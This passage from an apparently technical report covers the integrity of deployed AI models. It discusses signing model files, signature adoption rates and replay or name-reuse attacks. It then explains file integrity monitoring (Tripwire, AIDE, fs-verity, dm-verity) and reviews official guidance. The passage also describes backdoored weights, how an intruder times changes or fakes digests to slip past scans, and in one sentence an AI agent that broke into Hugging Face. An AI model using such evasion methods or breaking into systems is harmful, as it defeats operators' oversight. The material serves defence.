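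Most users do not check model files at all, judging by the study of GitHub projects described earlier. Those who check only when they see a signature are hardly better protected, because a malicious hub can alter the model and delete the signature file, so that it looks like any other unsigned model.

A user who accepts any valid signature may accept one made by an impostor. When Mithril Security uploaded its altered model under the name EleuterAI, it could have produced a valid signature with an account of the same misspelt name. The OpenSSF tool therefore has the user supply the expected identity when verifying a Sigstore signature. IBM gives its users both the email address used to sign Granite models and the login service that confirms it. Users need both because a different login service might confirm the same address for someone else.

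Checking a model's signature on one's own machine protects against a malicious hub, which could show a "signed" badge on an altered model. According to Sigstore, users who trust the hub can leave verification to it. The hub's check still protects them from an outsider who has tampered with its storage.

Even a careful user can depend on the hub for the key. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes how to verify models from NGC, NVIDIA's model catalogue. The user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, all from NGC. An intruder who controlled the whole service could replace all three, and verification would still succeed. The hospital can largely avoid this by saving the certificate once, confirming it with NVIDIA through another channel, and using the saved copy from then on.

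Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, tried a design that relies on the hub even more. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) explains that Kaggle signed each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity. This is convenient and would reveal changes made after the upload. But the hub both confirms who the uploader is and makes the signature, so a malicious hub could sign an altered model in anyone's name. The real publisher might notice the false signature in Sigstore's log, but is unlikely to check the log if they never arranged to sign anything.

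### How many publishers sign

People were neglecting checksums for models before language models became popular. In 2017, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg) examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of trained models. It hosted 39 models, mostly for recognising images. Each entry was meant to include a SHA-1 digest of the weights, which a download script checked correctly, but 22 entries had no digest. For another model, Network in Network, the digest did not match the file. Its entry had 49 stars, and none of its 24 comments mentioned the mismatch.

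Gu and colleagues found in the entry's history that its owner had changed the digest once, but neither the old nor the new one matched. They suspected that the owner had updated the weights and forgotten to update the digest again. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) later cited the mismatch as "indicating tampering", which goes beyond the evidence. The mismatch does show that a real attack could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

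*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) has the most recent broad count of signatures on Hugging Face, which covers 2023. It compares Hugging Face with PyPI, Docker Hub (container images) and Maven Central (Java packages).

| Registry | Signed in 2023 | Valid, among those signed |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | 0.2% | 48.4% |
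| Hugging Face | 0.1% | 23.9% |

The researchers looked for signatures on 2.02 million Hugging Face commits, which are recorded changes to a repository. About 1,240 commits were signed, and 296 of those signatures were valid, or about one for every 6,800 commits. The count predates the OpenSSF format and leaves out repositories with fewer than five commits, so the present rate could be quite different.

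Maven Central is the only one of the four that requires signatures, and a much larger share of its files are signed. However, requiring signatures does not ensure that they are valid. Nearly all the invalid signatures on Maven Central and PyPI came from key problems, such as expired or missing keys. Among Maven files whose keys eventually expired, publishers had signed 16.8% after the expiry date. An operator who rejects every invalid signature will therefore mostly be rejecting files whose publishers managed their keys poorly. Sigstore's short-lived certificates should reduce this problem because publishers no longer have keys to renew.

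The researchers could not find out why so many signatures on Hugging Face failed. The site showed whether a signature was valid, but Hugging Face did not publish the keys and declined to share them. Users therefore could not repeat the check themselves, which removes much of the benefit of signing.

NVIDIA has gone furthest among the large publishers. It has signed all of its own models in NGC since March 2025, using the OpenSSF format. It signs each model just before publication, after optimising and packaging it, so the signature does not protect against earlier changes. For a model that NVIDIA did not train, such as Llama 3.1, a valid signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA released, but not that they match Meta's.

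Kaggle's progress is less clear. OpenSSF says it integrated the format into Kaggle, but in the same article it calls the work an experiment and a prototype, and doesn't give the number of signed models. IBM signs its Granite models but still describes the feature as experimental. Judging by Maven Central, a signing requirement from a major hub would probably increase adoption more than further announcements would.

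### Stolen keys, old versions and reused names

A thief who copies a publisher's private key can sign anything in the publisher's name, and every verifier will accept it until users learn to stop trusting the key. The 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, which CoSAI cites as an example of a leaked key, is better described as a compromised build process. The intruders inserted their code before SolarWinds signed its software, so a hardware key device would not have helped. The company signed the altered software itself, much as Amazon's pipeline did with the altered coding assistant.

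Sigstore's signing keys are hardly worth stealing because their certificates expire so quickly, so an attacker will target the publisher's account or build system instead. If an intruder uses a stolen account for five minutes to sign a tampered model, the signature stays valid for as long as genuine ones do, because verification checks whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing. The publisher then has to announce the digest of the tampered version, and users have to block it.

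An intruder can also do harm without forging anything. Suppose the laboratory releases a model with a dangerous flaw in its chat template and fixes it in the next version. Someone who controls the download site can offer the old files under the new version's name, and they will pass verification because the signature is genuine and every digest matches. Short-lived certificates don't prevent this replay attack, because old signatures are meant to remain valid.

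The hospital can defend itself by recording the root digest of the version it has approved and accepting nothing else. It then has to learn of new versions from a source other than the download site. A publisher can help by signing the version number together with the files, so that a verifier can reject anything older than the installed version. In the OpenSSF format as published in June 2025, such extra fields were optional and not yet supported. Some software updaters also have the publisher regularly sign a short statement of which version is current. If an intruder withholds the latest statement, the previous one expires and the updater raises an alarm.

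If a publisher closes its account and the hub lets someone else register the name, any script that downloads the model by name will fetch the new owner's files. A signature protects the user if the expected identity is independent of the hub, such as a company's own certificate. If the identity is the hub account's name, as in Kaggle's design, the signature protects the user only if the hub never reassigns names. Email addresses carry a similar risk, because whoever buys a lapsed domain can receive its mail and may be able to log in as the former owner.

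*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that Sigstore's log records who signed a file but not which site distributed it, and that the same signed file uploaded to two sites has the same signature on both. This is harmless when the user checks the signer and the digest, because the file is then the same from either site. It is dangerous when a program looks for a company's internal model by name, finds a public one with the same name, and accepts it because it has a valid signature, regardless of who signed it.

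In the Caffe collection, an attacker could easily have replaced a bare digest along with its file. Gu and colleagues noted that an attacker could edit the collection's public wiki so that a model's link led to a new entry with a tampered file and a matching digest. The file would then have passed the download script's check. The digests still had some value because the weights were usually on a different server from the entry, and someone who broke into only the weights server could not have changed the digest.

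## Periodic integrity checks on a deployed system

A signature check verifies the files when the hospital installs them, but someone could still alter them during the months they spend on the server. A file integrity monitoring program can detect such changes. It recomputes the digests of the deployed files on a schedule and raises an alarm if any of them differs from its reference digest.

### The monitoring loop

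The first two steps prepare the check, and the rest repeat for as long as the service runs.

1. **Fix the scope.** List every file that can affect the service, and every folder in which no new file should appear.
2. **Record the reference.** Hash a copy that has just passed its signature check, sign the resulting manifest, and store it where the server can't write.
3. **Scan at start-up.** Check all the files before the server loads any of them, and refuse to start if one differs.
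4. **Scan on a schedule.** Repeat the check every T hours while the server runs.
5. **Compare.** Verify the manifest's signature, then look for changed, missing and added files. If everything matches, report this to another machine and wait for the next scan.
6. **Raise the alarm** if anything differs, and stop sending requests to the server.
7. **Restore.** Save the altered files as evidence, replace them from a verified copy, and scan again.
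8. **Investigate** before returning the server to use.

Steps 3 and 4 catch different alterations. A server normally reads its weights only when it starts, so a start-up scan can stop an altered weights file before it affects any letters. The application may reread the system prompt for every request, so a change to the prompt takes effect immediately. Only a scheduled scan will find that change while the server is running.

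### Tripwire and AIDE

Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University released Tripwire, which popularised this kind of monitoring, in November 1992. Before then, administrators kept checklists of file sizes, modification times and simple checksums, but an intruder with full control of a machine could reset the times and pad an altered file until its checksum matched the old one. *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) showed how easy this padding was. On an ordinary workstation of the time, finding a match for the login program took 0.42 seconds with a 16-bit checksum and four hours with a 32-bit one.

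Tripwire used cryptographic hash functions. When Kim and Spafford computed 128-bit digests for 254,686 files, no two files had the same digest. One of their functions was MD5. Researchers later learned to construct pairs of files with the same MD5 digest, so a new system should use SHA-256 or an equally strong function.

*Experiences with Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1994) describes a program with four modes. The first builds a baseline, a database of the digests and attributes of every file in scope. The second builds a new database and compares it with the baseline. The other two update the baseline after a legitimate change, either for files that the administrator names or by prompting the administrator about each change. Every entry has a mask that determines which attributes may change without a report. Tripwire uses the masks saved in the baseline and ignores those in the current configuration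 file, so an intruder who can't alter the baseline can't suppress reports by editing the configuration file.

AIDE (Advanced Intrusion Detection Environment) is a free program that works similarly. *The AIDE manual*, by Lehti, Haber and colleagues, gives the commands: `aide --init` builds the baseline, `aide --check` compares the disk with it, and `aide --update` does both. It advises building the baseline before connecting the machine to a network. A line such as `/srv/model p+u+g+s+sha256` would make AIDE check the permissions, owner, group, size and SHA-256 digest of everything in the model's folder. SUSE's *Intrusion detection with AIDE* suggests running the checks regularly through cron, the standard Linux scheduler.

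Early reports about Tripwire are encouraging but give little indication of how often it works, because nobody knows how many intruders it missed. By early 1994 several thousand sites were using it, and Kim and Spafford knew of at least seven where it had revealed an intruder. During a wave of break-ins that year, Spafford asked online whether any site running Tripwire had been broken into, and none said it had. He and Kim thought the most likely explanation was that people who install such a program also secure their machines unusually well.

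At dozens of other sites, Tripwire detected changes that colleagues had made without telling anyone. Administrators saw hundreds of changed programs and then learned that someone else with full access had changed them. A model server with several engineers and a coding agent will probably produce many such alarms.

### How long an alteration can go unnoticed

Suppose scans are instantaneous and run every T hours, and someone alters a file at a random time and leaves it altered. The wait until the next scan is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and T hours, so the alteration goes undetected for T/2 hours on average and T hours at most.

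An intruder may also undo the change after d hours. If d is less than T, the scan catches the change only if it comes within those d hours, which has probability d/T. The probability of missing it is therefore

1 − d/T

| Time between scans | Average exposure | Longest exposure | Chance of missing a change undone after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 97.9% |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 91.7% |
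| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 50% |

If the hospital's model summarises 600 letters spread evenly over the day, an altered prompt would affect an average of 300 letters before a daily scan detected it, or about 12 with hourly scans. The agent that broke into Hugging Face averaged more than a hundred actions an hour. At that rate, an intruder could take more than 2,400 actions between two daily scans.

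The formulas assume that the intruder doesn't know when the scans run. If they run on the hour, an intruder can alter a file at one minute past and restore it at five minutes to, and no scan will detect the change. Exponentially distributed gaps between scans, averaging T hours, remove this advantage because knowing when the last scan ran doesn't help predict the next. The average exposure rises to T, and the chance of missing a change undone after d hours becomes e<sup>−d/T</sup>. For a 30-minute change and scans averaging one an hour, this chance is 61%. With a fixed hourly schedule, it is 50% if the intruder picks a random time and 100% if the intruder knows the schedule and avoids the scans.

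Even irregular scans fail against an intruder who watches the list of running programs and restores the original file as soon as a scan begins. For this reason, some Tripwire users tried to hide the program, and one started it through a chain of three scripts. Kim and Spafford doubted that hiding it was worthwhile. Spafford had heard of an underground publication that warned intruders to take special care on machines with Tripwire, so disclosing its use might deter some of them. Deterrence is less promising against an automated attacker, which may try every machine it can reach.

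### What a full scan costs

Scanning more often catches alterations sooner but takes more computing time. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. A program that hashes 2 gigabytes per second needs 70 seconds to check it, or about 2% of one processor core's time if it runs every hour.

Actual speeds depend on the hash function. eBASH's *Measurements of hash functions on one machine* (2026) reports how many processor cycles per byte many functions take on one core of a 2022 laptop chip, listed at 1.6 billion cycles per second. The speeds below are that clock speed divided by the cycles per byte.

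| Hash function | Cycles per byte | Speed | Time for 140 GB | Share of one core, hourly scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLAKE3 | 0.93 | 1.72 GB/s | 81 seconds | 2.3% |
| SHA-256 | 2.05 | 0.78 GB/s | 179 seconds | 5.0% |
| MD5 | 4.77 | 0.34 GB/s | 417 seconds | 11.6% |
| SHA3-256 | 6.02 | 0.27 GB/s | 527 seconds | 14.6% |

MD5 is weaker than SHA-256 and also slower on this chip, so speed is no reason to keep using it. BLAKE3, published in 2020, is more than twice as fast as SHA-256 and can also split a large file across several cores. However, publishers' manifests often contain SHA-256 digests, so an operator who prefers BLAKE3 has to check those first and then compute a second set.

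These times don't include reading the files from disk. If the disk delivers only half a gigabyte per second, a scan will take 280 seconds with either BLAKE3 or SHA-256, because both hash data faster than the disk supplies it. The scan also competes with the model server for the disk, which matters most when the server is starting.

Frequent scans can be counterproductive. Two large sites ran Tripwire every hour with every available hash function enabled, and each run was still going when the next began. An operator should measure how long a full scan takes before choosing the interval T. On the chip in the table, SHA-256 can scan the 140 gigabytes once an hour using 5% of one core. Halving T halves the time an alteration can go undetected, but doubles the processor time spent on scanning.

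The weights account for most of the overhead of periodic hashing. The prompts, templates, scripts and configuration files are small enough to hash every minute. Changes to these files are also the most likely to take effect without a restart, so it makes sense to check them much more often than the weights.

### Checking a random sample of the blocks

An operator could instead hash a few randomly chosen blocks of the weights in each scan. If an intruder has altered a fraction p of the blocks, a random sample of n blocks includes at least one altered block with probability of about

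1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If 1% of a file's blocks are corrupted, checking 300 blocks at random has a 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one of them. The size of the file makes almost no difference. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, gives a similar example in which checking 460 of 10,000 blocks detects 1% corruption with more than 99% probability. Its method was designed for customers who want to know whether a storage company still has their data. Sampling works well for this because a company that deletes data to save space has to delete a lot of it to save a worthwhile amount.

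Someone tampering with a model doesn't need to change much. A 140-gigabyte file contains about 34.2 million blocks of 4,096 bytes. If only one block has changed, a random sample of 300 has about a 1 in 114,000 chance of including it. At one sample an hour, the operator would take 13 years on average to detect the change. The rank-one edit of Llama-3.1-8B described earlier alters about 0.7% of the file, so a sample of the same size would detect it about 89% of the time, but other backdoors need far fewer changes.

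Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge that spot checks can't detect the corruption of a single byte. They therefore add error-correcting codes, which store the data with enough redundancy to repair small changes. An attacker then has to alter many blocks to do lasting damage, and sampling easily detects changes on that scale. This method suits an archive, but a model server would have to run the repair step every time it loaded the weights, and checking all the weights would be simpler.

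Checking the file section by section is better than random sampling. A program that hashes a different twenty-fourth of the weights each hour reads about 6 gigabytes at a time and covers the whole file once a day, so it will find any lasting change within a day, even one of a single byte. The 300-block sample reads only 1.2 megabytes, but the operator of one model server rarely needs to reduce reading that far.

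### The gap between check and use

A start-up scan also leaves a gap, because the checking program reads the whole 140-gigabyte file before the loading program reads it again. If each read takes 70 seconds and goes through the file in the same order, about 70 seconds pass between hashing any particular byte and loading it. If an intruder changes the byte in that time, the altered byte is loaded even though the file passed the check.

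An attacker could alter a file after it is checked but before it is loaded. The loading program can prevent this by reading the file once, hashing the copy in memory, and using that same copy. The server must not answer any requests until the digest matches. The program can hash a safetensors file while loading it, but it has to finish hashing a pickle file first, because a malicious pickle file could run code before the result is known.

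Linux can also check data each time a program reads it from disk. Hashing the whole file for every read would be far too slow, so the system uses a hash tree. It divides the file into blocks of 4,096 bytes and computes a 32-byte digest for each. It packs these digests into blocks of the same size, 128 to a block, and hashes those blocks in turn. This continues until a single block remains, and the digest of that block is the root hash. For 140 gigabytes, the tree looks like this:

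| Level | Number of blocks |
|---|---|
| The weights | 34,179,688 |
| First level of digests | 267,029 |
| Second level | 2,087 |
| Third level | 17 |
| Fourth level | 1 |

The four levels of digests take up 1.1 gigabytes, about 0.8% of the size of the weights. To verify one block of weights, the system hashes it and the four blocks above it, 20 kilobytes in all, and compares the result with the root hash. To avoid detection, an intruder who alters a block of weights would also have to alter each digest above it, up to the root hash, so the operator only has to protect the root hash, which is 32 bytes long.

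### fs-verity, dm-verity and IMA

The Linux feature fs-verity applies a hash tree to individual files. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity*, the kernel (the core of the operating system) builds the tree once and makes the file permanently read-only. It then verifies all data that programs read from the file and returns an error if a block doesn't match. The kernel keeps a record of which parts of the tree it has already checked, so verification adds little overhead when a file is read from start to finish, but reading scattered blocks is slower.

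A program can also request the file's fs-verity digest, which covers the root hash and the file's size. Retrieving it is as quick for a 140-gigabyte file as for a one-kilobyte file, because the kernel has already computed it. A start-up script can compare the digest with a signed reference almost instantly, and the kernel checks the data as the server loads it. The fs-verity digest differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest, so the hospital can't look it up in a publisher's usual manifest. The hospital has to check the download against the manifest first, then record the fs-verity digest itself.

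fs-verity protects a file's contents but not its name. An intruder with write access to the folder can delete the protected file and put an unprotected one in its place. The kernel can require a valid signature on every fs-verity file, but an intruder can still swap the names of two signed files, for example to replace this year's chat template with last year's. The loading program therefore has to confirm that the file has fs-verity turned on and has the digest expected for that name. It should then read from the file it already has open, because an intruder could replace the file before the program reopened it.

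With dm-verity, the hash tree covers a whole disk volume, including the folders and file names. Renaming or swapping a file changes the blocks that store the names, and the kernel would detect this. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* states that there is "no other authenticity beyond this point" than the root hash, so the machine has to get that hash from a trusted source. This is normally a verified boot, in which each startup stage checks the next. The volume is read-only, so a new version of the model needs a new volume and a new root hash. This is inconvenient for files that change every day but suits model weights that stay the same for months.

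One dm-verity option, intended for machines with little memory or processing power, verifies each block of data only the first time it is read. It detects changes made while the machine was off but misses those made while it was running. This gap can affect a model server even though the server reads the weights only once, when it starts. If an engineer restarts the server program without restarting the machine, the program reads the same blocks again and the kernel does not recheck them.

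Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) adds rules about which files to hash and what to do with the results. The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* lists three functions. Appraisal compares a file with a stored digest or signature and can refuse access if they don't match. Audit writes the digest to the system's log. Measurement keeps a separate list of digests, protected by a security chip, so that an independent machine can later check which files this one used.

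The Linux kernel documentation (2008) describes IMA as recording executables "and other sensitive system files". Model weights are not executables, so an operator should check that IMA's rules cover them. IMA can use fs-verity digests instead of ordinary ones. The server can then open the weights file without hashing all 140 gigabytes, and the data is also checked on every later read.

| Method | When the check happens | What can still get through |
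|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan | Every T hours | A change undone before the next scan |
| Start-up scan followed by loading | Just before loading | A change between hashing and loading |
| Hashing the copy in memory | During loading | A change to that copy afterwards |
| fs-verity | At each read from disk | A replacement file whose digest nobody checks |
| dm-verity | At each read from disk | A different volume with its own root hash |
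| IMA appraisal | When a program opens the file | A file that the rules leave out |

Scheduled scans are still needed when files are checked at each read. Read-time checks detect an altered block only when a program reads it, and a server that has been running for a month may not have read its weights since the first day. A scan would detect the alteration earlier, while the logs that could explain it still exist. Scans can also detect changes that bypass read-time checks such as fs-verity. An intruder who turns off fs-verity by replacing a file will probably cause a mismatch in the next scan.

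### Where to put the checker

An intruder with administrator rights on the server can defeat all these methods. They can edit the reference digests to match the altered files, replace the checking program with one that always reports success, cancel the scheduled checks, or exclude a folder from them. Lehti and colleagues admit that AIDE's program and database can be altered like any other file.

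The traditional remedy is to keep the checking program, its configuration and the baseline out of an intruder's reach. Lehti and colleagues recommend storing all three on read-only media and connecting the media only during a check, so that an intruder can't study the configuration to find unwatched folders. AlmaLinux's *Intrusion detection environment* suggests an easier alternative: leave the three on the server but keep their digests or signatures elsewhere. The operator then has to verify all three before every scan. The checking program also shouldn't rely on other programs on the server to compute or compare digests, since an intruder could replace those too.

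In the early 1990s most Tripwire users who protected their baseline kept it on a separate, closely watched server. AIDE supports a similar arrangement in which each machine computes its own digests and a central machine compares them with the reference. This is practical for a company with many model servers, and an intruder on one server can't alter the reference digests or suppress the alarm. The central machine should treat a missing report as a failed check, because otherwise an intruder could avoid detection by stopping the reports.

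Central comparison still depends on the server computing its digests correctly. An intruder with full control of the server can resend digests from before the alteration. The central machine can prevent this by sending a new random number with each check and requesting the digest of that number followed by the file. It needs a copy of the weights to verify the result. But an intruder who keeps the original weights in another folder can still compute the correct digest from them while the model server loads the altered ones.

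An intruder who controls the server could make it report the expected hashes for altered files. The operator can rule this out by hashing the files on a machine that the intruder doesn't control. Many cloud and storage systems can take a snapshot of a disk and attach it to another machine, which then reads the files with its own software. This still checks only what is on the disk. Someone who takes over the storage system itself could present clean files in the snapshot and altered ones to the server. Having the server check the files each time it reads them would help against that.

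Separate accounts matter as much as separate machines. If one administrator can log in to both the model server and the central machine, anyone who steals that person's password can alter both the files and the reference digests. The same applies to an AI agent that maintains the servers. It may need write access to the model's folder, but not to the manifest, the signing key or the scan schedule.

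### Authorised updates

A legitimate update changes digests just as an attack does. Kim and Spafford at first resisted letting users update individual entries in the baseline because they feared that easy updates would make people careless about protecting the baseline. Users later ranked the feature among the most important, because files changed for unforeseen reasons and rebuilding the whole baseline each time was tedious.

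An engineer who has seen fifty harmless alarms may accept the next one without checking it. If that alarm was real, the altered file becomes part of the new reference. Fully automatic updates are worse because they accept every malicious change. Lehti and colleagues describe a compromise in which the file integrity checker AIDE builds a new reference database every night, but a person decides when it replaces the old one.

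The operator of a model service can avoid most of these alarms because they usually know in advance what will change. The release process signs a manifest for the new version before anyone installs it. The new files go into a new folder, the checker verifies them there, and the server switches over at its next start. The old version still matches its own manifest. An alarm then deserves attention because it means that a file changed without a release, through either an attack or a breach of the company's own rules.

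Periodic integrity checks only work if engineers have no reason to bypass the signing process. Someone will eventually need to fix a broken prompt urgently, and if signing a new manifest takes an hour, that person will probably edit the file directly and explain the alarm later. A quick emergency procedure that still requires a second person's approval is safer than a slow one that people ignore.

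Integrity reports also need to be short enough to read. Kim and Spafford thought that even the most dedicated administrator could not read three hundred lines a day from each machine, and that important changes would get lost among the rest. They preferred to record only relevant changes, because filtering the report afterwards might remove something that matters. SUSE notes a similar problem with its package manager's verification command, which lists every changed configuration file and leaves the administrator to find the important ones.

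### Files that change by design

Some files on a model server change in normal use, so checking them against a fixed digest would raise an alarm at almost every scan. Excluding them from the scan avoids these alarms, but an intruder can then hide things among them. Lehti and colleagues show how a careless exclusion makes this worse. A rule meant to ignore only the file `/var/adm/utmp` also ignores a folder called `/var/adm/utmp_root_kit`, unless the rule ends in a dollar sign, which marks the end of the name.

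Adapters are the most important of these files because they change the model's behaviour. If a company trains a new adapter every week, the training job can sign each one, and the server can accept only adapters on the signed list. If the system updates an adapter continuously from users' feedback, no digest stays valid for long. The program that updates the adapter can sign each saved version, but the signature shows only that the program wrote the file and does not stop someone from corrupting the adapter through malicious feedback.

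Caches, which include compiled code, downloaded files and partly processed data, need different treatment because the server can rebuild them. Some libraries run code from their cache, so the safest rule is to empty caches at every start and let the server rebuild them from verified files. If rebuilding takes too long, the operator can build the cache once, add it to the manifest and make it read-only.

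Logs should grow, but their existing entries should never change. Tripwire has a setting for growing logs that reports a file only if it shrinks or its other attributes change, so it would miss an intruder who overwrites an old entry with one of the same length. A stronger check records the log's length and digest at each scan. The next scan hashes only that many bytes from the start of the file and compares the result with the recorded digest. Sending log entries to another machine as they occur is better still.

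Kim and Spafford, who designed Tripwire, also suggested planting files that nobody has a reason to open, with names such as `master-passwords` and useless contents. If a file's last access time changes, someone has been looking through the system. At the time, they had not heard of anyone using this method well. Many Linux systems now update access times only occasionally, so an alert from the system's audit log would be more reliable.

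### Responding to a mismatch

The operator should decide in advance what each mismatch will trigger, so that staff don't have to debate it while a clinic is waiting. An altered weights file, prompt, template or script should stop the server, but a changed licence text need only produce a message. If every mismatch stopped the service, an intruder who could edit any file in scope could keep the hospital's model offline by changing one character every hour.

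If the hospital has several servers, it can take the affected one out of use, scan the others and then let them carry on. If it has only one, doctors will have to read the letters themselves for a while, which is inconvenient, but continuing to serve a possibly altered model could harm patients. Operators face a similar choice when dm-verity finds a bad block. By default, it returns an error to the program that asked for the data, but the operator can set it to log the problem and continue, restart the machine, or halt it. Logging alone is a poor choice for weights, because the server still loads the altered numbers.

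A mismatch can come from faulty hardware as well as from an attack. One administrator discovered a failing disk through Tripwire because he read its reports every day and rarely looked at the system's error messages. Comparing the file with a clean copy usually helps to distinguish the two causes. A few flipped bits or a run of unreadable blocks suggest faulty hardware, while a changed sentence in a prompt or a neat change to a single matrix does not. dm-verity can repair small faults with error-correcting data, and it checks the repaired block against its digest before using it.

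Engineers should copy the altered files to separate storage before restoring anything, since these files may be the only evidence of what the intruder wanted. The replacements must match the signed manifest for the current version. A backup made after the alteration would contain the altered files, and an old release with a valid signature might bring back a flaw that the publisher has since fixed.

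Restoring the file does not remove the intruder, and if a stolen password or a vulnerable program let someone change the weights once, they can do it again. It is safer to build a new server from verified files and replace every password and key stored on the old one than to repair the old one.

The investigators also have to work out which answers to distrust. The file's modification time is weak evidence because an intruder with administrator rights can set it to anything. The last successful scan is a better starting point, provided that the intruder could not falsify its result. With daily scans, the hospital may have to review a full day of summaries (600 letters at the earlier rate), compared with about 25 letters with hourly scans. If the server restarted after the last successful scan, the investigators need to find out which version it loaded, because an intruder could have altered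 the weights, restarted the server and put the original file back.

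## What official guidance and law require

Most official rules on file integrity let organisations decide which files to check and how often, but the payment-card industry requires at least one file comparison a week. The newer texts on AI explicitly mention model weights but set no minimum frequency for checks. The two main European laws require results without prescribing any kind of check.

### General security rules

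*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. US federal agencies must apply it, and many companies adopt it by choice. Its control on altered files is SI-7, and the main text is reproduced in *System and Information Integrity (SI)* from FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. Under SI-7, an organisation must use tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information, and must act when they find one. The organisation decides which files to list and what action to take. Model weights count as information, but SI-7 protects them only if they are on the list.

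An extension called SI-7(1) deals with timing. The organisation chooses one or more of these options:

- at start-up
- at chosen events, such as a shutdown, the installation of new software or the discovery of a new threat
- at a frequency it sets itself

The hospital needs only one option, so it could choose start-up alone. A change to the system prompt could then go unnoticed until the next restart, perhaps months later.

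NIST's integrity control, SI-7, doesn't require cryptographic digests. NIST lists parity checks and cyclic redundancy checks as examples of suitable methods, although an attacker can easily defeat both. A separate extension, SI-7(6), requires cryptographic methods such as signed hashes. FedRAMP includes SI-7 and SI-7(1) in its baselines for Class C and Class D services, but not SI-7(6). Class D adds signature checks before installation, which don't detect later alterations.

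FedRAMP also seems to have dropped a minimum frequency. myctrl.tools' *SI-7(1) Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity*, a third-party reference page, lists FedRAMP's required frequency as at least monthly, but FedRAMP's own page, based on a May 2026 edition of the catalogue, sets no frequency.

An agency can still set its own schedule for integrity checks. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) System and Information Integrity (SI) Standard* (2025) requires them at start-up or restart, after configuration changes and security events, and at least monthly. A monthly check is the only sensible reading, though the garbled sentence attaches "at least monthly" to the installation of new hardware. The list of files to check includes operating systems, drivers and applications, and is open-ended, so it could include model weights, though it doesn't name them. The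 standard also requires weekly malware scans. Any exception needs the approval of the department's chief information security officer.

Contracts with banks and card companies require businesses that handle card data to follow the payment-card standard, PCI DSS. Under requirement 11.5.2, as reproduced on the site WithPCI, a business must have a tool that compares critical files at least once a week and warns staff when someone changes, adds or deletes one. According to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 11.5.2*, critical files are usually ones that rarely change but whose alteration could indicate an intrusion. Monitoring tools normally come with a list of these files for the operating system, and the business has to add those of its own applications. Weights and templates fit the description well, but ready-made lists are unlikely to include them.

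A hospital that takes card payments has to follow PCI DSS for its payment systems, but not for a separate model server. If it applied the standard's minimum of one scan a week to the model, then at 600 letters a day an altered prompt would affect an average of 2,100 letters, and at most 4,200, before a scan found it. With a scan every 30 days, the average would be 9,000 and the maximum 18,000.

### Guidance written for AI systems

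NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is joint advice from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in four other countries. It is for organisations that run AI systems made by someone else on their own premises or in a private cloud, which describes the hospital exactly. The agencies recommend that operators:

- confirm the origin and integrity of each file with signatures and checksums
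- hash every release and keep the hashes in a secure vault or a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys
- keep code, models, parameters, configurations, data and tests under version control
- watch the model's architecture and settings for unauthorised changes
- prepare to return automatically to the last known good version

This is the most complete official list for an operator, and it includes the tests, which are easy to forget. The agencies' example of encrypting safetensors files to protect their integrity is misleading, because encryption alone only hides a file's contents. Encryption reliably reveals changes only if the operator chooses a method that also authenticates the data.

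The agencies call for "continuous scans" of models and the machines that host them, but don't say whether hourly or daily scans would be enough. The practices are voluntary, and the agencies warn that they may not suit every environment.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published newer guidance on AI supply chains and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand agency's copy of the revised text, recommends checksums, hashes and signatures for data, models and software. Unlike the 2024 advice, it warns that these methods only compare a file with its source, so they miss anything altered before publication. It also recommends that operators keep a registry of verified, tested and approved model versions.

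The 2026 text concentrates on how an organisation obtains a model. After that, it relies on testing and monitoring the model's behaviour, which can easily miss a targeted edit, and it doesn't repeat the older document's call for continuous scans. A hospital that followed only the 2026 text might never hash its files again after approving them. The two documents are more useful together, and the 2026 text refers readers to the older one.

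In their 2026 advice, the agencies suggest pruning or fine-tuning a downloaded model to disrupt any malware hidden in its weights, but because this changes the weights, the operator then has to record and protect a new digest. The agencies also recommend reproducible builds, in which the user assembles the model from its components and compares a checksum. This works for code and packaging, but not for the training of a large model.

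NIST also published guidance for developers in 2024. SP 800-218A adapts general advice on secure software development to generative AI. It recommends that developers protect weights and configuration parameters from unauthorised changes, and give customers hashes or signatures to check. The guidance is voluntary and does not specify how often to run checks.

NIST's next project could fill the gap that SI-7(1) leaves. An overlay is a set of controls tailored to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, formerly Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, will apply the general catalogue to AI, including model weights and configuration settings. NIST could use an overlay to state that weights belong on the SI-7 list and to suggest how often to check them. It had aimed to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but *Control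 Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), issued for a workshop in January, was still an outline. The finished overlays won't bind companies, because NIST lets organisations adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

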